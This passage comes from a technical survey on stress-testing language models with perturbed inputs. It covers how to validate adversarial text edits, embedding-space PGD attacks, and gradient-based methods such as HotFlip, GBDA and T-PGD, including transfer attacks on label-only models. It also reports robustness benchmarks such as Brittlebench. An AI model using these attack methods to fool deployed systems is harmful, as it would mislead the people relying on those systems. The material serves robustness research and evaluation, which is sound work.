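Jin and colleagues had also asked people to judge TextFooler's output, with much better results. They took 100 film reviews that had fooled an LSTM and 100 SNLI pairs that had fooled BERT, and gave each task to two native English speakers. The judges marked each perturbed text as similar to the original (1 point), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0). The average was 0.91 for the film reviews and 0.86 for SNLI. TextFooler's score of 3.37 on short film reviews in the later study equals 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1.

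Part of the gap probably comes from the wording of the question put to raters. Morris and colleagues warn that people tend to call two sentences "similar" when they share most of their words, even if the meanings differ. "The film was slow but surprisingly good" and "The film was slow but surprisingly bad" are similar in that sense. Asking whether the change preserved the meaning directs attention to the one word that differs. How much of the gap this explains is unclear, because the studies also differed in raters, rating scales and target models.

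Jin and colleagues also had people label the original and perturbed texts in shuffled order. The labels for the original and perturbed versions agreed for 92% of the film reviews and 85% of the SNLI pairs. For a sentiment test, this agreement is better evidence of fairness than either meaning score, because the test depends only on the label. Grammar ratings fell only slightly, from 4.22 to 4.01 out of 5 for the film reviews and from 4.50 to 4.27 for SNLI.

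### Filtering examples with human raters

A tester can also discard an attack's unfair results instead of tightening the attack itself. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) did this in *Adversarial GLUE* to build AdvGLUE, a benchmark of perturbed texts for five standard language tasks. An automatic filter first kept only examples that fooled all three models (BERT, RoBERTa and a group of RoBERTa models). For word-level attacks, it also rejected examples with more than 15% of the words changed.

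Five crowd workers then labelled each remaining example. These workers had first labelled 20 ordinary test items and got at least 85% of them right. An example stayed in the benchmark only if at least four of the five gave it its original label. The table gives success rates before and after both filters, averaged over the three models.

| Attack | Film reviews, before | Film reviews, after | MNLI, before | MNLI, after |
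|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 95.4% | 9.0% | 61.5% | 1.6% |
| SememePSO | 89.1% | 8.3% | 78.5% | 3.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 39.8% | 4.0% | 65.0% | 2.6% |
| SCPN (paraphrase) | 65.4% | 6.9% | 87.7% | 6.8% |
| TextBugger (typos) | 88.1% | 8.9% | 69.4% | 8.9% |

The typos held up best on MNLI, where loose synonyms are especially likely to change the right answer.

Wang and colleagues conclude that around 90% of the examples either changed the meaning or misled the annotators, but their own breakdown suggests a lower figure. The automatic filters removed 60–80% of the examples, some of them because they fooled one model but not the other two, which doesn't make an example unfair. The raters then rejected 50–70% of the rest, 30–40% because they disagreed with each other and 20–30% because they agreed on a different label.

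Even that share may be higher than in a random sample, because examples were kept only if they "fooled" all three models. As with CAT-Gen's examples, an edit that changes the right answer will seem to fool any good model, so this filter tends to select such edits.

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) reached a still harsher estimate in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*. They had people judge individual word substitutions, then combined the results in a probabilistic analysis, which indicated that 96% to 99% of the attacks they examined did not preserve the meaning. Such an estimate depends heavily on the number of replacements. If each replacement independently had a 50% chance of being acceptable, three in one review would all be acceptable only one time in eight.

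### A worked specification

*Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) compares defences against word substitution using a standard test that sets four limits for every attack.

| Limit | AG's News | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms per word | At most 50 | At most 50 |
| Words changed | At most 30%, or 13 in an average item of 44 | At most 10%, or 20 in an average review of 208 |
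| Sentence similarity | At least 0.84 | At least 0.84 |
| Queries | 50 × number of words, or 2,200 for an average item | 50 × number of words, or 10,400 for an average review |

The query limit follows from the number of synonyms, since a greedy search that replaces each word at most once needs about one query per synonym to try them all. Under the news settings, an attack on the film review could change two words and use 350 queries.

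Li and colleagues set the limit at 50 synonyms because allowing more barely lowered BERT's accuracy further. They set the share of changed words in a similar way, and took the similarity threshold from TextFooler. These limits make defences comparable, because every defence faces the same attack. They don't establish that the perturbed texts are fair tests, since none of them is based on human judgements. TextFooler was already using the 0.84 similarity threshold when its output scored 3.28.

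### Language models as judges

Human raters are slow and expensive, so many recent tests use a language model to check the edits. Chiang and Lee (2023) ran an early trial in *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*, giving models the same instructions and questions as English teachers. The models gave higher ratings to the perturbed texts that the teachers also rated higher. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports agreement above 92% on whether paraphrases are equivalent, across all four of its datasets.

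When nearly all the edits are good, a judge that approves everything will agree with people most of the time, so high agreement can be misleading. Romanou and colleagues had GPT-5 check 2,400 questions with typos, deleted stop words, or split or merged words. It found only five (0.2%) in which the edit had damaged information needed for the answer, for example by breaking up "greater than". On a smaller sample, it agreed with human experts 94% of the time. Since the judge flagged almost nothing, most of the other 6% were probably edits that people rejected and the judge approved, so the true share of bad edits could be several percent.

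A better check is to plant errors and count how many the judge misses. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, did this with product reviews in which a language model had added or removed a negation in an edit that was supposed to leave the opinion unchanged. Klein took edits that both judges, Qwen3.8-27B and gpt-oss-120b, had accepted and added one known error to each. The table shows how often the judges still accepted the edit, with 50 cases per row.

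| Planted error | Qwen accepts | gpt-oss accepts | Both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 98% | 86% |
| Opinion reversed | 8% | 14% | 6% |
| Opinion made stronger or weaker | 18% | 68% | 16% |
| Words garbled | 12% | 32% | 10% |
| Minor fact changed | 76% | 88% | 70% |

Both judges detect most reversals, such as "good" becoming "bad". But gpt-oss-120b alone would often miss a change from "good" to "superb", which matters if the task is to predict a star rating. The acceptance rule allows minor factual changes by design, so it would be unsuitable for factual questions.

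Requiring two judges to agree can also discard many correct edits. On restaurant reviews with human labels, Klein's two judges (here with an older Qwen model) rejected 84% of the edits that had failed to change the opinion as intended. Of the edits that both judges accepted, 94% were correct, up from 83% before filtering. But they also rejected half of the correct edits, so the accepted ones may not represent the whole set.

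The question a judge is asked matters for models as it does for people. Tran found that a model judging whether the meaning had stayed the same often rejected prompts with an added persona or emotional phrase, although such additions need not change the right answer. Tran also reports the edit distance next to the judge's verdict, because a judge can easily approve a text that has hardly changed.

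### A checking procedure

These steps combine the methods above:

1. Write down the four parts of the attack, with every threshold, the sentence encoder, the query limit and any texts that the checks skip.
2. Decide what has to stay the same. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) distinguishes validity, which means that people still give the text its original label, from naturalness, which includes whether they suspect an edit. A sentiment test needs validity, while a test of scam messages meant to deceive people needs both.
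3. Take about 100 successful examples at random. Mix in some unedited texts and some deliberately bad edits.
4. Have at least five people label each text without seeing the original or the expected label. Compare their agreement on edited and unedited texts, because people disagree about some clean texts too.
5. If the meaning has to stay the same, show both versions and ask whether the change preserves the meaning. Don't ask whether the texts are similar.
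6. To check more examples than people can read, use two language models as judges. First measure how they do on the human-labelled sample and the planted errors.
7. Report the success rate before and after removing unfair examples.

Suppose an attack succeeds on 80% of inputs and raters confirm the original label for 60 of 100 sampled successes. The corrected success rate is 0.8 × 0.6 = 48%, with a sampling margin of about 8 points either way. This may underestimate the share of inputs that have a fair adversarial example, because the attack stopped at its first success. If that one was unfair, a longer search might have found a fair one. Putting the constraint inside the search, as Morris and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

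Several signs suggest that a test is unfair even before anyone has rated the examples:

- The success rate collapses when the similarity threshold rises slightly.
- The attack changes a large share of the words, or the texts are so short that a similarity check skips them.
- The same odd grammatical error keeps appearing in the perturbed texts but not in the originals.
- Several strong models give the same "wrong" answer, which may mean that the right answer has changed.
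- The model that wrote the edits is also the only judge of them.

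## Testing in embedding space and relating it to text edits

Perturbing a model's embeddings avoids the huge search that text edits require, but most of the resulting vectors don't correspond to any text. A model may therefore fail in embedding space even if no text edit would cause the same failure.

### Computing the perturbation

Let X be the embeddings of a text, with one row of numbers per token, and let δ be a table of the same shape. The model processes X + δ instead of X. The length of δ, written ‖δ‖, is the square root of the sum of all its squared entries, and it may not exceed the radius ε. The cheapest method takes a single step along the gradient g of the loss. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text*, write it as

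δ = ε · g / ‖g‖

Dividing by ‖g‖ gives the step a length of ε. If the loss were linear over that distance, it would rise by ε‖g‖, and no other step of the same length would raise it more. Numbers with larger gradients change more, so the words that most affect the loss move furthest, whereas the fast gradient sign method for images changes every number by the same amount.

Suppose again that "good" in the film review has the embedding (0.8, 0.3) and the gradient (−2, 1), and ignore the other words. The gradient has length √5 ≈ 2.24. With ε = 0.1, the step is (−0.089, 0.045), which moves the embedding to (0.711, 0.345) and should raise the loss by about 0.22.

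The gradient may point elsewhere after the move, so projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and computes a new gradient before each one. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, give the update as

δₜ₊₁ = Π( δₜ + α · gₜ / ‖gₜ‖ )

where α is the step size and gₜ is the gradient at X + δₜ. The projection Π leaves a perturbation alone if its length is at most ε. Otherwise it multiplies the perturbation by ε/‖δ‖, which shrinks it to length ε without changing its direction.

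With α = 0.06 and ε = 0.1, the first step on "good" gives δ = (−0.054, 0.027). If the gradient there is (−1, 2), the second step adds (−0.027, 0.054), for a total of (−0.080, 0.080). Its length, 0.114, exceeds ε, so the projection shrinks it to (−0.071, 0.071), and the perturbed embedding is (0.729, 0.371).

Each step requires one forward and one backward pass. A tester needs enough steps to reach the edge of the ball of allowed perturbations, which is at least ε/α steps when starting from zero. To check whether PGD was finding the maximum, Zhu and colleagues ran it from 100 random starting points on RoBERTa models, with a step size of 0.005 and a radius of 1% of ‖X‖. The runs ended at almost the same loss. Zhu and colleagues then used 2,000 steps per text for their measurements.

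### What the test measures and who can run it

PGD estimates the largest rise in loss within the radius:

ΔL = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(X + δ, y) − L(X, y)

The rise in loss when a text's embeddings are perturbed shows how sensitive the model is near that text. On RTE, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, Zhu and colleagues found a median rise of 0.00051 for an ordinary RoBERTa model whose loss on the clean texts was 0.00045. This corresponds to a fall in the probability of the correct answer from about 99.95% to 99.90%. The rise is tiny partly because for each text they chose a radius within which a reference model made no mistakes. Researchers can use such figures to compare how smooth two models are, but not to tell how easily either can be fooled.

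People can't check whether a perturbation in embedding space changes the right answer, because there is no text to show them. Zhu and colleagues assume that the answer stays the same when δ is small. This is plausible for a vector very close to that of "good", but less so as δ grows, because a large enough perturbation could turn the vector for "good" into the vector for "bad".

To run the test, someone needs the model's weights to compute gradients and a way to feed vectors into the model after the tokeniser and the embedding table. The developer can do this, as can anyone who downloads an open-weight model. A person typing into a chat window can't, because typed text reaches the model only as rows of the embedding table. *Bridge the Gap Between CV and NLP!* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) notes that attacks with full access have few real-world uses and that researchers mostly run them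 to reveal weaknesses.

### The same gradient in both spaces

HotFlip, the gradient method for character and word edits, relies on the same information as the embedding step. A token's one-hot vector x selects its embedding e from the table, so e is the sum of x⁽ᵏ⁾eₖ over all tokens k. Raising the entry for token b by a small amount adds the same small multiple of e_b to the embedding. By the chain rule,

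∂L/∂x⁽ᵇ⁾ = e_b · ∇ₑL

Subtracting the same expression for the original token a gives

∂L/∂x⁽ᵇ⁾ − ∂L/∂x⁽ᵃ⁾ = (e_b − e_a) · ∇ₑL

The left side is the score HotFlip (Ebrahimi et al.) uses to rank replacements. The right side is the estimated rise in loss from moving the embedding from e_a to e_b. Both methods therefore use one gradient to make a linear estimate of the change in loss. HotFlip can move the embedding any distance but must end on a token, while the embedding step can go in any direction up to a distance of ε.

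Suppose the vocabulary has just three tokens, with the same gradient of (−2, 1) at "good".

| Token | Embedding | Distance from "good" | HotFlip score |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | (0.8, 0.3) | 0 | 0 |
| fine | (0.7, 0.5) | 0.22 | (−0.1)(−2) + (0.2)(1) = 0.4 |
| decent | (0.3, 0.1) | 0.54 | (−0.5)(−2) + (−0.2)(1) = 0.8 |

A ball of radius 0.1 around "good" contains no other token. The gradient step ends at (0.711, 0.345), which is 0.10 from "good", 0.16 from "fine" and 0.48 from "decent", so the nearest token is still "good". Every other perturbation of that size also maps back to "good", because a point must be at least 0.11 from "good", half the distance between "good" and "fine", before it can be closer to "fine".

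### Is an embedding attack always stronger?

Zhu and colleagues call their embedding attack "strictly stronger than a more conventional text-based adversary" because it can change embeddings in ways that no text edit can. To be strictly stronger, it would also have to be able to make every change that the text attack can make.

In the example, the embedding step with ε = 0.1 raises the loss by an estimated 0.22, less than the 0.8 from replacing "good" with "decent". The embedding attack is certain to raise the loss at least as much as either replacement only when the ball includes both of their embeddings, which takes a radius of 0.54. Replacing several words at once requires a larger radius. If k words each move a distance D, the whole perturbation has length D√k, so three replacements as distant as "decent" need a radius of 0.93.

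The radii used in practice can be far too small to include even a close one-token substitution. If all of a model's token embeddings have the same length ℓ, a text of n tokens has ‖X‖ = ℓ√n, and the 1% radius that Zhu and colleagues used to check PGD is 0.01ℓ√n. Two embeddings with a cosine similarity of 0.9 are about 0.45ℓ apart. The ball would therefore include a substitution this close only if the text had at least about 2,000 tokens, but RoBERTa accepts at most 512.

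δ cannot represent an edit that changes the number of tokens, at any radius, because it has the same number of rows as the original X. Adding a sentence adds rows to X, as does a typo that splits "good" into two tokens. The statement in *FreeLB* therefore holds only for replacements that keep the number of tokens the same, and only if the radius is large enough to include the substitutes' embeddings.

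An experiment by Ebrahimi and colleagues also suggests that resisting embedding noise is not enough to resist text edits. The HotFlip attack succeeded on 98.16% of test items against an ordinary character-level classifier, 87.43% against one trained on perturbed embeddings, and 69.32% against one trained on real character flips.

A more recent test confirms that small perturbations can stay close to the original tokens in a real model. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applied one PGD step with ε = 0.1 to the inputs of Llama 3.2 3B on six tasks, including news classification and summarisation. It then matched each perturbed vector to the token whose embedding had the highest cosine similarity, and found that 0% of the tokens had changed on all six tasks.

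It wasn't a close call. Liu and colleagues also measured how much more similar each perturbed vector was to its original token than to any other token, and the smallest gap they report for any task is 0.07. (The recorded perturbations had average lengths of only 0.04 to 0.06, although a full step should have length 0.1, so the test may have been milder than intended.)

Perturbations of this size can still lower a model's scores. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the six tasks in turn and tested it under five attacks, four of them in embedding space. It averaged 37.47 under attack and 55.21 on clean inputs. They don't report a separate score for each attack, and one of the five used synonyms and typos. But the two PGD attacks had the same limit of 0.1 as the lookup test. A model can thus be sensitive to changes that don't correspond to any text edit. A model that is stable throughout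 a small ball in embedding space may also fail on the nearest real substitute.

### Getting back to text

The simplest way to turn perturbed vectors back into text is to replace each one with the nearest token. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) traces this idea to a 2016 paper by Papernot and colleagues. *TextBugger* (2018) uses it as a baseline, taking a fast gradient sign step on all the embeddings and then rounding each one to the nearest token.

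In the three-token example, rounding returns "good" until the step along the gradient is longer than 0.14, then "fine". HotFlip would have chosen "decent", which has twice the score. Rounding picks tokens close to the path, even when a more distant token would raise the loss more. The loss computed at the perturbed point also doesn't apply to the rounded text, so the tester has to run the model again on that text.

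**Directions towards real words.** Sato and colleagues build the perturbation from arrows that point from the original word to other words. If dₖ is the arrow towards word k, scaled to length 1, the perturbation is

r = Σₖ αₖ dₖ

and one gradient step sets the weights αₖ. Each weight is proportional to dₖ · ∇ₑL, which is the HotFlip score divided by the distance to word k. For "fine" this is 0.4/0.22 = 1.79, and for "decent" it is 0.8/0.54 = 1.49. The order is now the reverse of HotFlip's, because dividing by distance measures the rise in loss per unit of movement.

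The word with the largest weight is a candidate replacement, but the perturbed vector still doesn't correspond to a word. With weights of total length 0.1, it lands at (0.706, 0.345), almost where the plain gradient step ended. Two arrows are enough to reach any point in a plane, so they don't really restrict the perturbation here. But Sato and colleagues use only about ten nearest neighbours per word, in embeddings with many more dimensions. *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text* (2019) describes the method as confining each perturbation to the subspace spanned by the arrows to those neighbours.

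**Search over token probabilities.** Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, avoid rounding with a method called GBDA. It gives every token in the vocabulary a probability at each position in the text, and the model's input there is the average of the token embeddings, weighted by those probabilities:

e(π) = Σⱼ πⱼ eⱼ

If "good" has a probability of 0.7, "fine" 0.1 and "decent" 0.2, the input is (0.69, 0.28). Gradient descent can adjust the probabilities smoothly, but the model might be fooled by a blend of words and not by any one of them. GBDA therefore uses a technique called Gumbel-softmax, which adds random noise gⱼ to each token's adjustable score Θⱼ and divides by a temperature T:

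πⱼ = exp((Θⱼ + gⱼ)/T) / Σᵥ exp((Θᵥ + gᵥ)/T)

At a low temperature, nearly all the probability falls on one token, so the input is close to a real embedding and the gradient still exists. GBDA minimises a sum of three terms. The first falls to zero once a wrong label beats the correct one by a set margin. The second penalises text to which a language model assigns low probability, and the third penalises differences in meaning, measured by the similarity score BERTScore. GBDA then draws whole texts from the probabilities until the model misclassifies one or GBDA reaches a limit.

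GBDA cut BERT's accuracy from 95.1% to 2.5% on AG's News and from 93.0% to 3.0% on IMDB. Guo and colleagues report that BERT-Attack, which substitutes words without using gradients, left accuracy at 10.6% on AG's News. But GBDA's altered news texts had an average cosine similarity to the originals of only 0.82, measured with TextFooler's sentence encoder. TextFooler's own cut-off is about 0.88, and raters still found that many of its texts had changed in meaning. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because TextFooler's applies to a 15-word window. Still, some of GBDA's successes are probably unfair, because its penalties only discourage changes in meaning, and the search can make such a change if it has a large enough effect on the model's prediction.

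A tester can also use the probabilities to attack another model whose weights are secret and which returns only labels, by drawing many texts from them and trying each one on that model. *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution* (2022) applies the same technique to parts of words, with penalties on length and visual difference, so that the changes look like character edits.

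**Decoding with a language model.** T-PGD, the attack by Yuan and colleagues, perturbs the embeddings with PGD, passes them through several layers of BERT and uses BERT's word-prediction layer to turn the result into text. Unlike nearest-token lookup, this decoder takes context into account. One small step usually decodes to the original sentence, so T-PGD continues from the perturbed vectors rather than the decoded tokens, letting the steps accumulate until a word changes. T-PGD computes gradients on the attacker's own copy of BERT, so it needs only final labels from the model under test.

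Decoding from a later layer keeps the text more similar to the original but fools the model less often. Yuan and colleagues also use a dictionary to filter out antonyms.

**Decoding from a latent space.** Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, introduced the Natural-adversary method from the opening tables. With a generator G that turns a vector of 100 numbers into a sentence, and an inverter I that turns a sentence into such a vector, the attack looks for

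x* = G(z*), where z* is the closest vector to I(x) such that f(G(z*)) ≠ f(x)

The search samples 100 vectors near I(x), decodes them and runs the classifier on the resulting sentences. If none changes the label, it widens the sampling range by 0.01 and samples again. It needs no gradients from the classifier.

The table shows results for three classifiers that predict whether one sentence follows from another. In the example, the first sentence is "The man wearing blue jean shorts is grilling", and the attack rewrites the second sentence, "The man is walking his dog".

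| Classifier | Accuracy | Average distance moved | Rewritten sentence that changed the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word embeddings | 62.04% | 0.12 | The man is walking by the dog |
| LSTM | 69.60% | 0.14 | The person is walking a dog |
| TreeLSTM | 89.04% | 0.26 | A man is winning a race |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the more accurate classifiers are more robust, since changing their answers takes a longer move in embedding space. But longer moves also change the sentence more. In a pilot study with 20 sentence pairs, people judged 81% of the sentences that changed the LSTM's answer similar to the originals, compared with 58% for the more accurate TreeLSTM. As with CAT-Gen's rewritten reviews, some of the changed answers may therefore be correct for the new sentences, which would account for part of the extra distance.

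If the decoder is poor, a short distance in such a space doesn't guarantee that the texts are similar. In *On Adversarial Examples for Text Classification by Perturbing Latent Representations*, Sooksatra, Khanal and Rivas (2024) built a similar attack that uses the classifier's gradients. Even before any perturbation, their system turned a report on American cyclists' Olympic medals into one about an India–Australia cricket match. Both are sports news, so the label still applied, but the text was no longer a version of the original.

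### Matching an edit to a radius

Instead of converting vectors into text, a tester can look for an embedding perturbation that affects the model as much as a given edit does. Li, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *PerturbScore*, define the effect of changing a text S into S′ as

Γ = ‖f(S′) − f(S)‖ / (‖f(S′)‖ · ‖f(S)‖)

where f gives the model's output as a vector. To find the matching radius, they do the following:

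1. Compute Γ for the edit.
2. Start with a radius of 0 and raise it by 0.01 at a time. At each radius, run PGD on the original embeddings for 15 steps, with a step size of 0.1.
3. Stop when the effect of the embedding perturbation is within 0.005 of Γ, and record the radius. If the effect overshoots this range, discard the edit.

They applied this to random word replacements and to replacements from TextFooler, with up to 30 changed words per text on IMDB and 15 on AG's News. For BERT on IMDB, 62% of the random edits had a matching radius of 0.1 or less, compared with 22% of TextFooler's. This makes sense because TextFooler picks more damaging replacements. The search for a matching radius often failed, and for BERT on AG's News they discarded about a quarter of the TextFooler edits as a result.

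Li and colleagues use the matching radius to check the usual measures of edit size. When TextFooler replaced five words in a news item about an Apple battery recall, BERT changed its label from "Sci/Tech" to "Business". After five random replacements, BERT kept the label "Sci/Tech" with 90% confidence. The two edits changed the same number of words and had nearly equal sentence similarities, 0.889 and 0.880.

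To see how common this is, they ranked the edits by each measure and used Kendall's correlation to compare each ranking with the ranking by matching radius. Kendall's correlation is the share of pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders, so a value of 0.6 means that about 80% of pairs agree. The table gives the range across two datasets, two kinds of edit and two versions of BERT.

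| Measure of the edit | Kendall correlation with the matching radius |
|---|---|
| Number of changed words | 0.44 to 0.52 |
| Sentence encoder similarity | 0.44 to 0.58 |
| BERTScore | 0.47 to 0.60 |
| Learned scorer | 0.70 to 0.83 |

The correlations for the standard measures are all below 0.6 before rounding. The learned scorer is a network that Li and colleagues trained to predict the radius from the original text, with each replacement inserted in brackets after the word it replaces. Its advantage depends on suitable training data. When they trained it on AG's News and tested it on IMDB, its correlation fell to 0.48, about the same as counting the changed words (0.49).

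Even with a matching radius, the two perturbations can be in different places. In the three-token example, replacing "good" with "decent" raises the loss by an estimated 0.8. A step of length 0.8/2.24 = 0.36 along the gradient gives the same rise, although "decent" is 0.54 away. That step ends at (0.48, 0.46), where the nearest token is "fine". Γ also doesn't measure the direction in which the output moves, so an edit that pushes a news item towards "Business" could match an embedding perturbation that pushes it towards "World". Li and colleagues acknowledge that a similar effect doesn't make the two kinds of perturbation equal.

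The radius is still useful for choosing ε. A tester could measure it for a few hundred realistic edits and run PGD with ε set to a typical value, so that the embedding test is about as severe for that model as the edits are. The tester still has to run the model on the edited texts to find out whether it withstands the edits.

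## Testing current language models with perturbed inputs

Most of the attacks described so far target classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels and give the same output for the same text. A general language model answers in free text and may answer the same prompt differently each time, and its training data may include the test questions. A tester therefore has to decide which part of the prompt to perturb, how to score the answer and how many times to run each prompt.

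Suppose a prompt consists of the question "Is this review positive or negative?", a film review, and the instruction "Answer with one word". A typo in the review tests whether the model can still read it, but a typo in the instruction may only make the model give a longer answer that the scoring program can't parse. Jain and colleagues avoid this by adding typos only to the text of the problem. In coding tasks, they perturb only the docstring, the plain-English description of what the code should do.

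Without such a restriction, the results can be hard to interpret. When Romanou and colleagues applied word-level edits to HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Llama 3.3 70B's score fell from 47.56% to 1.83%. Models had copied the errors into their code, for example by writing "numbe r" for a variable called "number", which stopped the code from running. The lower score is therefore weak evidence that the model misunderstood the requests.

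### Measuring a drop with paired inputs

Every perturbed question has a clean twin, so a tester can compare the two answers question by question. In the test of easily confused words mentioned in the opening section, Tran used 1,172 school science questions, and accuracy fell by an average of 0.85 points. Suppose that on one model, b = 30 of the roughly fifty changed answers went from right to wrong and c = 20 went from wrong to right. With n = 1,172 questions,

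drop = (b − c)/n = 10/1,172 = 0.85 points

standard error = √[((b + c)/n − drop²)/n] = √[(0.0427 − 0.0001)/1,172] = 0.60 points

The 95% interval is the drop plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or −0.3 to 2.0 points. It includes zero, so this test would not establish that the edit lowers accuracy. At the same rates, the test would need at least about 2,250 questions for the interval to exclude zero.

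Ignoring the pairing makes the estimate of the drop much less precise. If the model's clean accuracy is 60%, treating the two runs as separate samples gives an interval of about 4 points either side of the drop, compared with 1.2 points for the paired calculation. The paired interval is narrower because most questions get the same result in both runs and so add nothing to the uncertainty about the difference.

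Tran's models ranked fixed answer options by probability, so random sampling did not cause the fifty changes. When a model samples its answers, many will change without any perturbation. If it answers a question correctly 90% of the time, with or without a typo, the chance that one clean run and one perturbed run differ in correctness is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%. Two clean runs would differ just as often, so a tester should measure that rate too.

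Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the noise from sampling answers from the noise that comes from choosing one set of questions and not another. If the tester averages K answers to each version of each of N questions, the standard error of the drop is

√[(V_data + V_pred/K)/N]

V_data is the variance of the true drop across questions, and V_pred is the variance that sampling adds to a single pair of answers. If, for illustration, V_data is 0.02 and V_pred is 0.10, the standard error with 1,000 questions is 1.10 percentage points for one answer per version, 0.55 for ten and 0.46 for a hundred. Sampling more answers barely lowers it further, so a substantial reduction requires more questions.

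Wang developed this method for comparing two models and found that sampling usually adds more noise to a paired comparison than the choice of questions does. On HumanEval, an unpaired test can detect a difference between two models with accuracy around 50% only if it is about 11 points. Pairing and averaging together reduce the detectable difference to between 2 and 4 points.

Repeated runs are even more necessary for open-ended tasks. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 10–34% of the variance in output to differences between runs of the same model on the same prompt. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) measures the effects of sampling and wording separately, first running one prompt with ten random seeds and then running 30 wordings at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable token.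 Using temperature 0 keeps sampling noise out of the wording measurement, but users may be running the model at a different temperature.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that averaging over questions, wordings and runs does not reduce the variation caused by the choice of temperature, model and scoring method. The tester has to vary those choices and report the results separately.

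### Brittlebench

Romanou and colleagues first released Brittlebench in March 2026, and the figures here come from their October revision. They applied 15 perturbations to six multiple-choice benchmarks covering general knowledge, science, logic and mathematics. The table gives each model's average accuracy on unperturbed inputs and, for each family, the drop in points under that family's most harmful perturbation. The prompts contained no worked examples.

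| Model | Clean accuracy | Word edits | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5% | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.7% | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
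| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7% | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | None |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | None |

Word edits hurt every model more than paraphrases did, and every paraphrase raised the accuracy of the two Llama 3.1 models. But the comparison favours paraphrases. The word family's worst result comes from six perturbations and the paraphrase family's from only three, so the word family had more chances to produce a bad one. The typo program could also alter about half the words in a question, while GPT-4o wrote fluent paraphrases, which Romanou and colleagues acknowledge may have made some questions easier.

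Averaging the drops within each family of perturbations removes the first problem. Claude Opus 4.5 then loses 3.2 points to word edits and 0.1 to paraphrases, so the finding still holds. GPT-5 loses nearly as much to paraphrases (5.0 points) as to word edits (5.5). It loses at least 3.5 points under every perturbation except padding. That includes adding spaces around punctuation, which lowers no other model's score by more than 1.1 points.

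Individual perturbations within the same family can also differ widely in their effects. Adding five quotation marks at each end of the prompt lowered Qwen3 8B's score by 16.5 points, while adding five spaces at each end had no effect. Combining perturbations usually reduced accuracy further, and some pairs lowered Qwen3 8B's accuracy on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU by up to about 45%.

A single perturbation changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. Many of these changes may be small, because even a swap between two adjacent models counts. Romanou and colleagues also report rank correlations, where 1 means an identical order and one such swap gives 0.94. Added blank lines reordered the models much more than spaces around punctuation did, with average correlations of 0.63 and 0.91 respectively.

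Accuracy on clean inputs can also be a poor predictor of which model will handle typos best. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 models on sorting user requests by purpose. Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the highest accuracy on clean inputs, but typos reduced its accuracy by nearly nine times as much as they reduced Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's.

Romanou and colleagues also calculate how much of the variation in right and wrong answers comes from changes to the prompt. Suppose a model answers one question correctly in all four versions and another in two of four. Its overall accuracy is 0.75, so the total variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The variance between the two questions' averages, 1 and 0.5, is 0.0625. The remaining 0.125, or 67% of the total, comes from differences between versions of the same question.

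By this measure, the prompt accounted for roughly half the variance in most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. These shares are upper limits because each prompt ran only once, so any sampling noise counts as a prompt effect. They also depend on the chosen perturbations, since harsher edits would raise them.

### Reasoning and compressed models

Romanou and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning helped Claude Opus 4.5 only slightly with damaged questions. Three kinds of word edit lowered its accuracy by 2.79 points without reasoning and 2.38 points with it.

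In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that typos reduced GPT-5.4's accuracy more when reasoning was on. They took 100 questions from each of four datasets and, in 10% of the words, replaced one letter with one from a neighbouring key. Accuracy fell from 90.8% to 81.5% with reasoning off, and from 90.5% to 75.8% with it on. Wang's rule of thumb for paired comparisons, √[accuracy × (1 − accuracy)/N], gives a standard error of about 2 points, so the 5.7-point gap on the mistyped questions is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain.

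Zhu and colleagues also tested four open-weight models on 1,000 questions per dataset. Accuracy fell most on mathematics. Swapping two letters in 10% of the words reduced Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 84.5% to 56.9%, while adding fillers such as "um" left it at 84.0%. Fillers lengthen the prompt but, unlike letter swaps, don't split its words into unfamiliar tokens, which suggests that the splitting causes the drop in accuracy.

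Their direct test of this explanation gave less clear results. On 500 mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B scored 64.2% with mistyped keys and 66.2% with harmless padding of the same length, but 68.2% with swapped letters, which split the words just as much. By the same rule of thumb, differences of 2 points are within one standard error.

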